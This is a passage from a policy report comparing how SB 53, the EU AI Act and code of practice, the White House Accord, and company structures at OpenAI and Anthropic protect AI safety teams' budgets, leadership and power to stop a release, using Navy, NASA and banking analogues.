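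SB 53 may not protect staff who talk to outside evaluators, because it doesn't list evaluators among the people to whom staff can make protected reports. A court would have to decide whether the law covers a disputed dismissal like that of Tomek Korbak, who attributes it to communicating with METR.

SB 53 sets no minimum budget for safety and gives the state no general power to stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI would earn in about 13 minutes at its reported annual revenue of $40 billion. California's legislature can repeal the law, and Congress could override it. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to block state AI rules.

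The European Union has stronger penalties and says more about resources. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for managing severe risks, and to give the people in charge enough staff, money, information and computing power.

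Of the rules and pledges covered here, only the code says that safety staff need computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team was refused for months. It doesn't specify how much, but a safety team could still cite the clause in an argument over chips, and a regulator could ask a company to show that it complied.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act also bind companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It is too early to know whether the Commission would use these powers against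 a company whose safety team was shrinking during a quiet year.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents. Basu reports that the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking, hire outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results.

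In December, the companies added dates. Stan reports that each agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed.

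President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The government announced no way to enforce it, and any company could stop complying without breaking a law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described it as a start. The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so Congress or a later administration could make its promises legal requirements.

The Accord could still help a safety team. A company that had publicly promised to have an internal team would find it embarrassing to close the team in 2027, and an outside auditor might report that the team had no real power. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. The concern is reasonable, although Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter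 accreditation.

The Accord came out of a period of alarm and offers little protection once the alarm fades. It doesn't fix the safety team's size, computing power or right to stop a model, so a company could reduce all three and still keep its promise.

### Who holds the four powers

The table summarises the answers for each structure. For the submarine, space and nuclear programmes, "release" means permission to operate or launch.

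| Structure | Who sets the budget | Who can remove the head | Who can stop a release | Who can repeal the rule | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The Navy, with money from Congress | Navy leadership | Any of three separate offices | The Navy | Yes, inside the Navy |
| NASA's technical authority | NASA, separately from each programme | NASA leadership | The administrator, after hearing objections | NASA leadership | Yes, inside NASA |
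| Bank risk officers | The bank | The board, under Basel guidance | The bank's executives and board | Regulators | The post is, at large American banks |
| OpenAI's board committee | OpenAI, with no published figure | The foundation's board | The committee, as well as executives | OpenAI, within its promises to two states | Partly |
| Anthropic's scaling officer | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic's leadership | The chief executive and the officer, under the board | The board, after consulting the trust | Mostly a company policy |
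| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic | The trustees choose their successors | Nobody on the trust directly | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Yes, through the company's charter |
| INPO | Member power companies | Its board of industry executives | Only the NRC | Its members, at a cost in insurance | Membership is voluntary |
| SB 53 | The company | The company, but not in retaliation for a protected report | The company | California, or Congress by overriding it | Yes |
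| EU code and AI Act | The company, which promises adequate resources if it signs | The company | The company, or the Commission within the EU | EU lawmakers; a company can also leave the code | The Act is, the code is not |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | Any company can withdraw | No |

SB 53 and the EU rules make it riskier for an AI company to break a published promise, but executives still decide how many researchers and chips its safety team gets. The most direct remedy would be a budget that only the board can cut, set as a share of the company's computing power so that it grows with the company. Such a budget would still need defending, since Congress has taken money from its own protected health fund more than once.

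OpenAI's committee has the best-protected power to stop a release, and the EU has the largest penalties. Neither gives safety researchers their own veto like the one each of the Navy's three offices has.

### When separate teams become isolated or ceremonial

A safety team with a protected mandate can still fail to reduce risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large American banks increased their holdings of new, risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggested that the new officers wanted to maximise returns for shareholders, and that trading managers took less care because they now saw risk as somebody else's job. Engineers at an AI company could likewise take less care if they assumed the safety team would catch every problem.

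This finding seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's results because the two studies examined different things. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when banks appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much influence the risk function had. A bank that appoints a weak risk officer may end up with careless traders and nobody able to restrain them.

Advisory bodies can become ceremonial even when their members object loudly. In 2022, most members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members had to resign to get Axon to pause the project.

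Separate teams can also become isolated, which is the main argument for embedding specialists in research teams. But specialists who work closely with others can lose influence too. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their project team. The data scientists had to compromise on analytical practices they considered important.

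The Navy avoids much of this problem by keeping technical authority separate from programme management, while still having technical authorities discuss problems with programme managers before deciding. The technical authorities are also experts in the systems they judge. Many submarine designers and senior managers go to sea on each new submarine's trials, so their own lives depend on the work.

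An AI company could do something similar by having safety specialists work beside the people building its models, while a separate office sets the specialists' pay, gives them computing power and hears their objections. OpenAI's reorganization in July 2026 put safety staff beside the model builders, but under a research executive rather than a separate office.
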